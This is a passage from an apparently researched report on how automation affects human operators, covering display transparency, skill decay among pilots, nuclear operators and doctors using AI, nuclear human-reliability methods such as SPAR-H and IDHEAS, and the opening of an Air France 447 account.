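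The first two experiments covered automation that acts on individual parts of the plant, such as controllers that regulate a temperature or pressure, interlocks that block unsafe actions, and programs that switch groups of components on or off. Crews performed better when the displays made this automation visible. In the third experiment, automation took over the plant and carried out whole procedures. It had its own displays to show what it was doing, but crews did not perform better with them.

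One possible explanation is that the two kinds of display give the operator different information. A display that shows a controller already holding a valve wide open tells the operator something about the plant, such as that it has a leak the controller can barely offset. A display that shows a program on step 14 of a procedure mainly describes the program, so the operator still has to work out what the plant is doing and whether step 14 is a sensible response.

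The third experiment also weakens one defence of the lumberjack effect. Endsley had suggested that crews in the earlier procedure experiment might have coped well because the displays were unusually transparent. That remains possible, but when Skraaning and Jamieson tested transparency directly, it did not measurably help crews supervising procedure automation. They advise caution in extending the transparency principle to automation that acts as an agent. Likewise, a running list of an AI agent's steps may not prepare its supervisor to take over.

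## How unused skills fade

A supervisor who knows exactly what a machine is doing still can't take over if they have forgotten how to do the job. Skill decay, the loss of a trained ability through lack of practice, is the slower of the two losses that Bainbridge described. How much people lose depends heavily on the skill, and some skills last surprisingly well.

### How fast the loss grows

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies that trained people, left them without practice and then tested them again. The table gives the change in average score in standard deviations. As in the table of stress effects, the last column converts this change into an average person's rank among 100 people who had just finished training.

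| Time without practice | Number of results | Change in score | Rank out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | +0.02 | 51 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 | 16 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 | 6 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 | 18 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 | 26 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 | 8 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 | 15 |
| Over 365 days | 3 | −1.27 | 10 |

(The paper's abstract gives −1.4 for the longest gaps, but its results table gives −1.27.)

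The table shows more forgetting after two weeks than after three months, presumably because each row draws on different studies with different tasks. About half of the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only three from gaps of more than a year, so the evidence is weakest for the long gaps that matter most to someone supervising reliable automation.

Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the analysis using only skills that involve physical movement, such as inserting a breathing tube. Among studies published by 1998, accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations within a week and by 1.12 after six months to a year. These skills seem to decline little for weeks before the loss becomes serious.

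With newer studies added, Tatel estimated that accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations a month, on top of an initial drop of 0.25. The model predicts a loss of 0.48 after three months, 0.72 after six and 1.18 after a year. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a later journal article with the same monthly rates, reports that without regular use, people lose half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months.

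These rates are averages over very different tasks, and people lost accuracy more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results relevant to workplaces, found a much smaller overall loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship with time. A training manager can't set a refresher schedule from any of these figures alone.

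Tatel mostly compared the last attempt in training with the first attempt after the gap, because people relearn with each attempt, so later ones would hide some of the loss. Someone taking over from a failed machine may get only that first attempt.

### Why movements outlast procedures

In the analysis by Arthur and colleagues, performance fell by an average of 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive tasks. One likely reason for the difference is overlearning, or practising beyond the point where a person first gets a task right. Extra practice may strengthen the link between a cue and the response to it, and it probably makes the response more automatic, so it takes less concentration. In one study they describe, people who overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun forgot less of the procedure.

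Ordinary work gives people constant practice in some skills and little in others. A pilot flying by hand constantly makes small corrections, but may practice diagnosing a particular instrument failure only once a year in a simulator, or never. Errors in hand flying are also easier to notice. If the aircraft drifts, a needle moves and the pilot corrects it, but a pilot who forgets the sixth step of a procedure may see nothing wrong.

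The meta-analysis is weaker evidence for overlearning than for the gap between physical and cognitive tasks. Only 30 of its results included any information about overlearning, and the amount of overlearning varied little among them. Arthur and colleagues also expected skill at continuous tasks, such as tracking a target, to fade less than skill at fixed sequences of steps, but found the opposite. They suspect this is because most of the continuous tasks in their data were cognitive.

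In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees' well-learned hand-eye skills survived, but their ability to recall procedures, do mental calculations and picture the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly, according to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014).

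### Sixteen airline pilots without their automation

Airline pilots fly constantly, but automation does much of the work while they are supposed to follow along. Casner and colleagues tested whether this is enough to keep their skills intact. They put 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and removed the automation piece by piece.

Eleven of the pilots said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to keep up their skills. Only two said they also turned off the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer.

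Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. On arrival, pilots flying without the autopilot or flight director strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 15 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent on autopilot, and went off course once in 48 opportunities. Neither result differed significantly from the autopilot result. Pilots did worst with partial automation. When they abandoned a landing and climbed away by hand, they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and automatic throttle still on, compared with 2 of 32 with both off.

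The pilots did worse on the thinking tasks. Without the flight computer, 15 of the 16 could still tune a radio beacon, but only one completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to give up the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next.

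Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the alerts that identify faulty instruments, then made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but fewer worked out what. When one altimeter failed, 11 of the 16 pilots compared it with the others in the cockpit. The other five all strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed at once, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

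Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who mentally follow the automation keep their skills, while those who "set it and forget it" lose them. This is plausible because mental rehearsal is a form of practice, but distraction during the session could also have caused the errors without any loss of skill.

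### Precision and recent practice

*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, looked more closely at hand-flying and found clearer losses of skill. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots, both captains and first officers, from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Each flew an instrument approach by hand, without the flight director, and the researchers measured how far the aircraft strayed from the radio beams that mark the path to the runway. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or time since flight school.

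*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, an earlier experiment by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had far more flying experience, averaging 15,020 hours to the first officers' 3,374, but had made fewer landings in the previous month, averaging 3.4 to the first officers' 16.6. Seven of the captains (26 per cent) strayed outside the limits for a pilot's licence test, compared with two of the first officers (7 per cent). Nine failures are too few to support much of a conclusion on their own, but the captains' overall deviations were also more than twice as large.

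These results conflict less with those of Casner and colleagues than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and his co-authors recorded every small deviation. A pilot who has lost some precision can pass a test that allows wide margins and still do noticeably worse on one that records small deviations. Most of the long-haul captains also stayed within licensing limits. Together, the studies suggest that infrequent practice makes hand-flying less precise but does more harm to the ability to navigate and diagnose problems without help.

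None of these airline studies tested the same pilots twice, so they can't show directly that anyone's skill declined. In the earlier experiment, the captains were on average 20 years older than the first officers and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy. *Flying the Needles* compares four groups, which helps separate rank from fleet, but long-haul and short-haul pilots still fly different routes and usually different aircraft. The comparisons also can't isolate automation as the cause, because a long-haul pilot would land only a few times a month even without an autopilot. To test whether automation erodes skill, researchers would have to follow the same pilots for years, ideally after randomly assigning some to fly by hand more often.

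Pilots may not notice their own decline. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Haslbeck and colleagues report that Gillen's pilots also overestimated their skills.

### Requalification in nuclear plants

Nuclear operators can go much longer than pilots without using their emergency skills, because a reactor may run steadily for months and most operators never face a serious accident. American regulations try to make up for this with compulsory practice, under rules summarised in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026). A licensed operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to stay active, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before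 returning. Operators also take an annual operating test and rehearse specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

The equivalent American rule requires airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, about one a month. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck's earlier experiment were landing more than three times as often, and a quarter of them still strayed outside the licensing limits. Requiring a minimum number of landings doesn't ensure that pilots practise the skills they would need if the automation failed.

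Skills can fade even when operators rehearse an emergency once a year. At Tatel's average rate of decline, an operator's accuracy would be more than one standard deviation below its trained level just before the next rehearsal. The actual loss could be much smaller, since operators use related knowledge on every shift and follow written procedures in an emergency. Testing operators before refresher training would show how much skill they had kept, whereas a pass afterwards shows that they can relearn it.

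Requalification may also help explain why licensed crews coped well with failures in the nuclear simulator experiments on automation. If so, those results are less reassuring for workplaces where people supervise automation for years without rehearsing anything.

### Colonoscopy after the arrival of AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at several centres before and after the centres introduced such a system. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

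Gan and Gan consider this the closest observation of people losing the ability to check without a machine. But they warn that the study was observational and can't separate lost skill from changes in effort, patients or other conditions. For example, once a clinic has AI, the patients examined without it may be younger or healthier than earlier patients. Doctors would then find fewer adenomas even if they were as skilled as ever.

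Even if the doctors did get worse, they may not have lost the ability to recognise an adenoma. They might have become used to waiting for the AI to mark one and searched the screen less actively. That habit could disappear after a few sessions without AI, while a lost skill would need retraining. The unfamiliar conditions could also have affected their performance. In the 1998 meta-analysis, people lost about twice as much skill when the test conditions differed from those in training, though only four results involved different conditions. Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by having the same doctors judge recorded procedures at intervals, and by randomly choosing which clinics adopt the AI first.

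### Skills that people never acquire

The pilots and doctors in these studies had learned their skills before automation took over part of the work, but people who start their careers with the automation may never learn them. A pilot who has forgotten how to navigate by radio beacons can take a refresher course, while one who never learned needs the full course. Researchers who compare workers at a single point in time can easily confuse forgetting a skill with never having learned it, because both kinds of worker will fail the same test.

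Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand-flying assumes that pilots had mastered the skill. If flight schools spend less time teaching it, the result may not hold for the next generation of pilots. Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who hand tasks to AI agents may never develop the basic skills they need to become experts in those tasks. Experts can have the same problem just outside their own field, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language.

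Gan and Gan cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which AI assistance affected how people learned a programming library, and the effect depended on how they used the assistance. The experiment studied people learning a new skill, so it doesn't show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

### How much skill to keep in reserve

Gaube and colleagues include overseers' knowledge and skills among the factors that make oversight effective. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. But as Gan and Gan point out, the Act doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

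Gan and Gan model an organisation that reviews its work with an automated checker, which sometimes stops working. Human skill helps catch errors whether or not the checker is running. Some skill fades each period, and the organisation can pay for practice and training to replace it. A better checker leaves fewer errors for skilled people to catch, so an organisation that wants to minimise its total costs pays for less practice. This result holds even if everyone is careful and foresees the loss of skill.

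The table compares two organisations in their numerical example, which uses invented values.

| | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught ten periods into the failure | 77.8% | 71.5% |
| Errors missed on average over the long run | 15.0% | 8.8% |

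The organisation with the better checker misses fewer errors overall, so letting skill fade can be a reasonable choice. It becomes a bad one if errors during an outage are unusually harmful, or if outages and errors tend to happen at the same time. For instance, a software update might both disable the checker and introduce new faults.

An organisation could instead set a minimum, such as catching half of all errors during any outage. In the example, this raises costs by about 15 per cent with the best checker and not at all with the weaker ones. Reviewers can also become more suspicious during an outage. If they wrongly flag 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5 per cent, the share of errors they catch when the best checker first fails rises from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent without any extra skill.

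Promising to retrain people after a failure doesn't protect the decisions they make before the training takes effect. Let K* be the skill needed to meet the minimum, q the share of skill that survives each period and L the number of periods before new training helps. If no other training or practice adds skill in the meantime, the organisation must start with at least

K = K* / q^(L−1)

If people keep 90 per cent of their skill from one period to the next and training takes four periods to help, they need to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the required skill.

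An organisation can also use planted errors to measure reviewers' skill if it tests them with and without the checker. It has to count false alarms as well as misses, since someone who rejects everything will catch every error. Small tests won't reveal gradual decline. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 sound cases are too few to detect one period's loss in their example, so an organisation would need more cases, longer gaps between tests or results pooled across many people.

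### Practising without the machine

Regular work without automation is the obvious remedy, and some evidence suggests that even occasional practice helps. In Tatel's analysis, people who had infrequent opportunities to perform a skill lost accuracy 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly. That difference is large compared with the average loss of 0.08 a month, though the effect on speed was not statistically significant. The link between recent practice and precise flying also suggests that practice helps.

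In 2013, the FAA urged airlines to include more manual flying in normal flights and training, citing an increase in handling errors. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots kept up their manual skills and had little ability to find out how often they flew by hand.

The practice also has to match the skill. Casner and colleagues think that steering by the flight director probably doesn't maintain a pilot's instrument scanning, and that hand-flying does little for navigation or diagnosis if the flight computer still does both. They recommend more practice of the thinking tasks, and cite good evidence that computer-based simulators without a full replica cockpit can help maintain those skills. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than other pilots when the instruments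 failed, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar failures. Varied practice might work better, since it helped pilots handle new combinations of failures in a simulator.

Casner and colleagues also suggest teaching pilots to monitor the automation more actively, but doubt whether people can keep paying attention to a system that rarely fails. *Flying the Needles* recommends giving long-haul pilots more manual training or mixing short flights into their schedules. Both cost money, and Haslbeck and colleagues say the industry is cutting compulsory manual training with each new type of aircraft.

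Practice during real work also adds some risk, because people tend to be less accurate than the automation they switch off. An airline can limit the risk by choosing good weather and quiet airspace, but pilots then get no practice in difficult conditions. In medicine, the patient bears the risk, since a doctor who performs a colonoscopy without AI to stay in practice may miss a growth that the AI would have marked. Doctors can avoid this by practising on recorded cases or by giving their own judgement before they see the AI's. Requiring a first judgement didn't help physicians catch a failing AI in the heart-sound experiment, but it at least makes them use the skill.

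For people who review AI output, Gan and Gan suggest borrowing from the reactor rules: a minimum amount of checking without the AI, a regular test without it, and supervised work for anyone who falls short. They would base the minimum on the share of errors people need to catch rather than on hours worked. Organisations whose work can safely wait until the AI is running again may not need such a scheme, because pausing the work could be cheaper than keeping everyone in practice for a rare failure.

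## How nuclear analysts estimate the combined effect

In a real emergency, time pressure, stress and rusty skills often occur together, but most experiments study one of them at a time. Nuclear engineers can't wait for better experiments, because their safety calculations need an estimate of how often a crew facing all three will fail. Human reliability analysis is the field that produces these estimates.

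### Why a risk model needs a number

A plant's risk model, which engineers call a probabilistic risk assessment, follows chains of failures from a first fault to a damaged reactor core. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses its main water supply once every ten years, that the automatic backup fails one time in 1,000, and that the crew's manual remedy then fails with probability p. The plant will suffer core damage 0.0001 × p times a year on average. With the same equipment, that is once in a million years if p is 0.01, and once in about 12,000 years if p is 0.83. Leaving the crew out of the model amounts to assuming p is either 0 or 1.

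Here p is a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task. A performance shaping factor is a condition that raises or lowers p, such as stress or poor training. According to Xing and colleagues, there are about fifty methods worldwide for estimating these probabilities.

### How SPAR-H works

One of the simplest methods is SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC. It dates from 1995, and its current manual from 2005. The analyst starts with a base error rate of 0.01 for diagnosis, which covers all the thinking a task requires, and 0.001 for action, such as turning a switch. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (including displays and controls), fitness for duty, and work processes.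 Each rating has a multiplier, and the error rate is the base rate times all the multipliers. These are the multipliers for time, stress and training:

| Factor and level | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate time | certain failure | certain failure |
| Barely adequate time | 10 | 10 |
| Extra time | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expansive time | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| High stress | 2 | 2 |
| Extreme stress | 5 | 5 |
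| Low experience or training | 10 | 3 |
| High experience or training | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Normal conditions have a multiplier of 1.

*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains how to choose the levels. Time is barely adequate if the time available just equals the time required. High stress covers situations such as unexpected alarms or strange instrument readings. Extreme stress makes most people's performance deteriorate drastically, and it can come from a threat to their safety, self-esteem or professional status. Low training generally means less than six months of relevant experience or training, but an analyst may also choose it to account for the decay of skills that operators seldom rehearse. None of the eight factors measures the degree of automation, so an analyst who expects a crew to be out of the loop has to express this through one of the existing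 factors, such as complexity.

### Three pressures at once

Suppose a crew has barely adequate time to diagnose a fault, is under extreme stress and has little training for it. The multipliers are 10, 5 and 10, which makes a composite of 500. Multiplying the base rate of 0.01 by 500 gives 5, which can't be a probability. SPAR-H therefore includes a correction, where P₀ is the base rate and M is the composite multiplier:

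P = (P₀ × M) / (P₀ × (M − 1) + 1)

The result is 5 / 5.99, or about 0.83.

The correction multiplies the odds of an error instead of the probability, which makes it less arbitrary than it looks. A 1 per cent error rate means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 500 gives odds of 500 to 99, which is again a probability of 83 per cent. The table adds the three conditions one at a time.

| Conditions | Composite multiplier | Without correction | With correction |
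|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Barely adequate time | 10 | 10% | 9% |
| Barely adequate time, extreme stress | 50 | 50% | 34% |
| Barely adequate time, extreme stress, low training | 500 | 500% | 83% |

If doing nothing means certain failure and the crew can go wrong only in its diagnosis, its control over the outcome falls from 0.99 to 0.17. Yet none of the three conditions alone would push the error rate above 10 per cent. A manager who reviewed staffing, training and alarm design separately might therefore judge each problem tolerable.

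That 83 per cent is calculated, and nobody has measured it. The calculation assumes that each condition multiplies the risk by the same amount whatever the other conditions are. If that assumption is wrong, the crew's control may shrink much less, or the order of the problems may matter.

Stress often results from a shortage of time, so Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to count the same problem twice by penalising a crew under both headings. If this crew is stressed only because it is short of time, the analyst should leave stress at its normal level, which lowers the composite multiplier to 100 and the corrected error rate to 50 per cent.

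Analysts also have two rules for when to use the correction. The 2005 manual requires it when three or more factors are adverse, while Whaley and colleagues use it only when the uncorrected result would exceed 100 per cent. Under either rule, worse conditions can produce an absurdly lower estimate. For example, barely adequate time and low training together give an uncorrected error rate of 100 per cent. Adding high stress, which has a multiplier of 2, triggers the correction and reduces the estimate to 67 per cent. Using the correction every time would avoid this problem, because the estimate would rise from 50 per cent to 67 per cent.

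SPAR-H's treatment of time is a more serious problem. Whaley and colleagues suggest basing the time required for a diagnosis on how long a better-than-average operator would need. If the crew has only just that much time, an average operator won't finish, and more than half of crews could run out of time. Yet SPAR-H gives an error rate of only 10 per cent in this case if everything else is normal.

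### Where the multipliers came from

The manual doesn't clearly explain the origin of its multipliers, but two researchers at the laboratory, one of whom had helped create the method, later reconstructed it. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces most of them to the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which the NRC published as a handbook in 1983.

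SPAR-H's base error rate for diagnosis is THERP's median estimate for a control-room crew with 30 minutes to diagnose a fault. The time multipliers come from the same table, which gives an error rate of 0.1 for 20 minutes, 0.01 for 30 minutes, 0.001 for an hour and 0.0001 for a day. Increasing the available time from 20 minutes to 30 therefore cuts the error rate to a tenth. SPAR-H applies these ratios to tasks of any length, although the original figures describe one kind of diagnosis.

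The stress multipliers are THERP's figures for skilled staff following a procedure step by step. For diagnosis under extreme stress, THERP sets the error rate at 0.25, five times SPAR-H's 0.05. Boring and Blackman defend the lower figure as a balance between giving operators credit and acknowledging risk. The THERP handbook notes that data on extreme stress are scarce because experiments that induce it are difficult and ethically doubtful.

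In 1995 the developers based the training multiplier on THERP's comparison of skilled and novice workers under different levels of stress. The tenfold figure in that comparison applies to novices under heavy stress, so an analyst who multiplies by 10 for low training and by 5 for extreme stress may be counting some of the stress twice. The developers later used their own judgement to cut the multiplier for actions from 10 to 3, but left it at 10 for diagnosis.

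THERP had no figures for most conditions that improve performance, so the developers estimated many of those multipliers themselves. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not be independent and that the underlying data may not multiply as the method requires.

### Multiplying or adding

The NRC later asked Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine how methods of this kind combine their factors. In the example above, short time adds 9 percentage points to the 1 per cent base rate, extreme stress adds 4 and low training adds 9. Adding these effects together gives the crew an error rate of 23 per cent instead of 83.

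Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, interviewed eight people who had developed or researched these methods. Most of the methods multiply the factors' effects together. The developers generally said this was a historical convention without strong mathematical justification, and several were more interested in finding the causes of error than in the exact number. All but one believed the factors affect each other. They had treated the factors as independent mainly because nobody knew how to model the connections.

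The experiments that Baweja and colleagues reviewed mostly support adding the effects of separate conditions together. Studies of heat and noise, for example, generally found that when people faced more than one adverse condition, their performance fell by about the sum of the separate losses, and very rarely by more. But many of the studies covered only one or two conditions, so they can't show what happens when five occur at once. Baweja and colleagues recommend experiments that combine three conditions.

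Caution is also needed because losses that add up in a score don't necessarily add up in an error rate. Suppose a crew's performance score follows a normal curve, and the crew makes an error whenever its score falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below the usual average, which happens 1 per cent of the time. A condition that lowers the average by one standard deviation raises the error rate to 9 per cent. If two such conditions together lower the average by two standard deviations, the error rate rises to 37 per cent, whereas adding their separate increases in the error rate would predict 17 per cent.

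So even if an experiment finds that losses in test scores are additive, error rates could still climb much faster than addition predicts. They could also climb more slowly, because crews with plenty of margin could suffer several losses and still make almost no errors. On present evidence, the true figure for the crew in the example could be near 23 per cent, near 83 per cent or outside that range.

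### Joining lack of time to errors of judgement

The NRC's newer IDHEAS methods separate two ways to fail that SPAR-H mixes together. P_t is the chance of running out of time, and P_c is the chance of a cognitive error by a crew with enough time. Assuming that the two are independent, the chance of failing in at least one way is

P = 1 − (1 − P_t)(1 − P_c)

Because P_c includes the effects of hurrying, analysts don't have to decide whether a tight deadline counts as a shortage of time or as a source of stress.

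To estimate P_c, analysts consider 20 factors. Three of them set a base probability of error: how familiar the situation is, how complex the task is, and whether the crew has complete and reliable information. The other 17, which include stress and time pressure, training, staffing and mental fatigue, adjust that probability. For each kind of cognitive failure, such as failing to detect a problem or misunderstanding it, the formula is

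P = [1 − Π(1 − bᵢ)] × [1 + Σ(wⱼ − 1)] / R

Here the b's are the error probabilities from the first three factors, the w's are the weights of the others, and R allows for the chance that the crew catches its own mistake. The formula adds the effects of the 17 adjusting factors, then multiplies the base probability by the total. Analysts combine the results for the different kinds of failure to get P_c.

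The inputs in this example are invented. Suppose an unfamiliar situation has an error probability of 1 per cent and incomplete information has one of 2 per cent, which together give a base of about 3 per cent. Stress has a weight of 3 and fatigue a weight of 2. Each weight adds the amount by which it exceeds 1, so the multiplier is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, whereas multiplying the weights, as in SPAR-H, would give 6. If no other kind of failure matters and the crew has no chance to correct itself, P_c is about 12 per cent. If the crew also has a 20 per cent chance of running out of time, its total chance of failure is about 30 per cent.

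The assumption that the two ways of failing are independent is doubtful. A crew that misreads a fault loses time pursuing the wrong remedy, and a crew that is running late has less time to discover a mistake. Separating P_t from P_c makes each easier to estimate, but it can obscure failures that result from both.

Adding the weights can also produce impossible results. In a simulation by Baweja and colleagues, from about 1 per cent to nearly 50 per cent of scenarios had a probability above 1, depending on the kind of cognitive failure. They also found no precedent in other methods for dividing the factors into three that set the base probability and 17 that adjust it. They didn't rule out the division, but asked for more data to justify it.

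The main advantage of IDHEAS is that its developers have published the evidence behind it. Xing and colleagues sort that evidence into 27 tables, including one on time pressure and stress and another on factors acting together. The evidence comes from plant records, simulator runs, laboratory experiments, work outside the nuclear industry and expert judgement, so an analyst can check whether a weight is based on data from reactor crews or from people doing an unrelated task. The range of sources is also a weakness, because someone still has to decide how far a result from a laboratory memory test, for example, applies to a trained crew with written procedures.

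### Predictions against real crews

Researchers have tested some of these methods on licensed operators at the Halden simulator laboratory, which also produced the disputed studies of automation. For NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, 14 crews faced ruptured steam generator tubes and a loss of feedwater, each in an easier and a harder version. Thirteen teams of analysts who had not seen the results predicted how often the crews would fail at particular tasks. Two of the teams used SPAR-H.

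The predictions for the hardest tasks were often far too low. The table compares some of the results with the predictions of a team from the National Autonomous University of Mexico, which used a simplified version of THERP.

| Task | Crews that failed | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a leaking relief valve within five minutes | 7 of 7 | 2.5% |
| Reduce reactor pressure promptly, harder rupture | 2 of 14 | 2.5% |
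| Reduce reactor pressure promptly, easier rupture | 1 of 14 | 0.4% |
| Start emergency cooling before core damage, after missing the first deadline | 0 of 7 | 31% |

The prediction in the first row was too low by a factor of 40. The NRC's own team, using a similar method, predicted a 2 per cent error rate for identifying and isolating the ruptured generator in the harder scenario. Half of the 14 crews failed to do so in time, though all of them eventually did.

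The task with the leaking valve was close to impossible. The valve's indicator gave no clear sign of the leak, the procedure directed the crews elsewhere, and better evidence appeared only after the five-minute limit. But the analysts knew about the time limit and had detailed descriptions of the scenario, so a good method should have let them predict how hard the task was.

The teams also disagreed. Even after NRC set aside the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the remaining predictions typically differed by a factor of up to about 100 for the tube ruptures and about 10 for the loss of feedwater. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic, so a regulator can't correct for the error by choosing one known for caution. The teams did better at ranking the tasks: as a group, they predicted higher error rates for the hardest tube-rupture tasks than for the easier ones.

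The study provides little evidence about whether low predictions were right, because if none of 14 crews fails, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 per cent to 13 per cent. The predictions that missed by a wide margin are more informative, because seven failures in seven attempts would be almost impossible if the true rate were 2.5 per cent.

### What the analysts overlooked

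Many of the low estimates came from assuming that the crew had no more thinking to do once it had opened the right emergency procedure. The Mexican team left diagnosis out of its tube-rupture calculations for this reason. In the simulator, the crews still had to interpret readings, choose between procedures and judge when a step had worked. Other analysts described such difficulties in their reports but didn't raise their estimated error rates to account for them.

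The harder loss-of-feedwater scenario shows how this happens. The crew had to begin feed-and-bleed cooling, the drastic step that the supervisor at Davis-Besse put off, before the steam generators boiled dry. Two of the three water-level readings were faulty, which hid the condition for starting. Of the ten crews whose results the researchers could analyse, seven missed the deadline. Many were absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply and didn't question the levels. Of the three crews that began in time, one did so because it had recognised the faulty readings, and two because the reactor pressure was high.

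The researchers judged that crews who noticed the condition had enough time to act, so a shortage of time was not the main cause. The crews lacked reliable information and had little attention left to notice that they lacked it. This supports the idea that control depends on attention and information, but not the idea that every loss of control comes from stress or haste.

SPAR-H could have produced a reasonable estimate for this task. Its multiplier of 50 for missing or misleading instruments gives a diagnosis error rate of 50 per cent, not far from the seven in ten crews that failed. An analyst who rated the instruments as normal would have got 1 per cent from the same method. The right rating is easy to choose once the result is known, but the example suggests that recognising which condition will trouble the crew can matter more than the precise size of a multiplier.

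Crews also differed in ways that a single error rate does not show. They moved through the procedures at different speeds and in different orders, so they faced different plant conditions later in the same scenario. In some struggling crews, the supervisor became absorbed in details and lost track of the overall situation. A multiplier for poor training or teamwork describes an average crew, which may differ from the crew on shift during an emergency.

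The predictions were too pessimistic about recovery. Analysts commonly assume that a crew that fails one task is more likely to fail the next, because the same misunderstanding may persist. Most analysis teams therefore predicted high error rates for crews that had missed the first deadline for feed-and-bleed cooling. All seven of those crews started the cooling in time to prevent core damage. By then plant conditions had changed, and new readings and further steps in the procedure gave them another chance to see what was wrong. A method that raises the predicted error rate after a first failure without considering this new information will underestimate how much control a crew can regain.

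## How the causes combine in accidents and rescues

In accidents, stress, haste and poor information often lead to one another, although reliability analysts rate them separately. Investigators can sometimes trace the sequence second by second.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals then blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing everyone on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, recovered the flight recorders from the seabed in 2011 and published its final report in 2012.

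At first the crew could still have changed almost everything that followed, mostly by doing very little. The aircraft was flying level, and the left-hand display showed the wrong airspeed for only 29 seconds. If the pilots had held a normal cruise attitude and thrust, they would probably have had a believable reading again within half a minute. But the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up sharply, to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The BEA attributes the size of this movement to startle, made worse by a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. The failure had also switched the flight controls to an unfamiliar mode, in which the aircraft rolled more readily and no longer had stall protection. The BEA considers surprise normal for any crew at that moment. It is less sure why the pilot kept pulling, but possible explanations include mental overload, attention fixed on the roll,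 and an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud.

For the next half-minute the crew could still have levelled off, and they nearly did. The other co-pilot noticed the climb and repeatedly told the pilot flying to descend. By 44 seconds after the disconnection, the nose had come down to about 6 degrees above the horizon and the wings were meeting the air at a safe angle. The other co-pilot then went back to looking for the fault.

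By this stage, poor information and divided attention were the main problems. Like the 737 MAX crews, the pilots received many warnings but no message identifying the cause. The fault display showed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and a maximum speed but no minimum. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. Both co-pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but that exercise did not produce the string of fault messages they now saw. The BEA thinks this difference may explain why neither called for the procedure.

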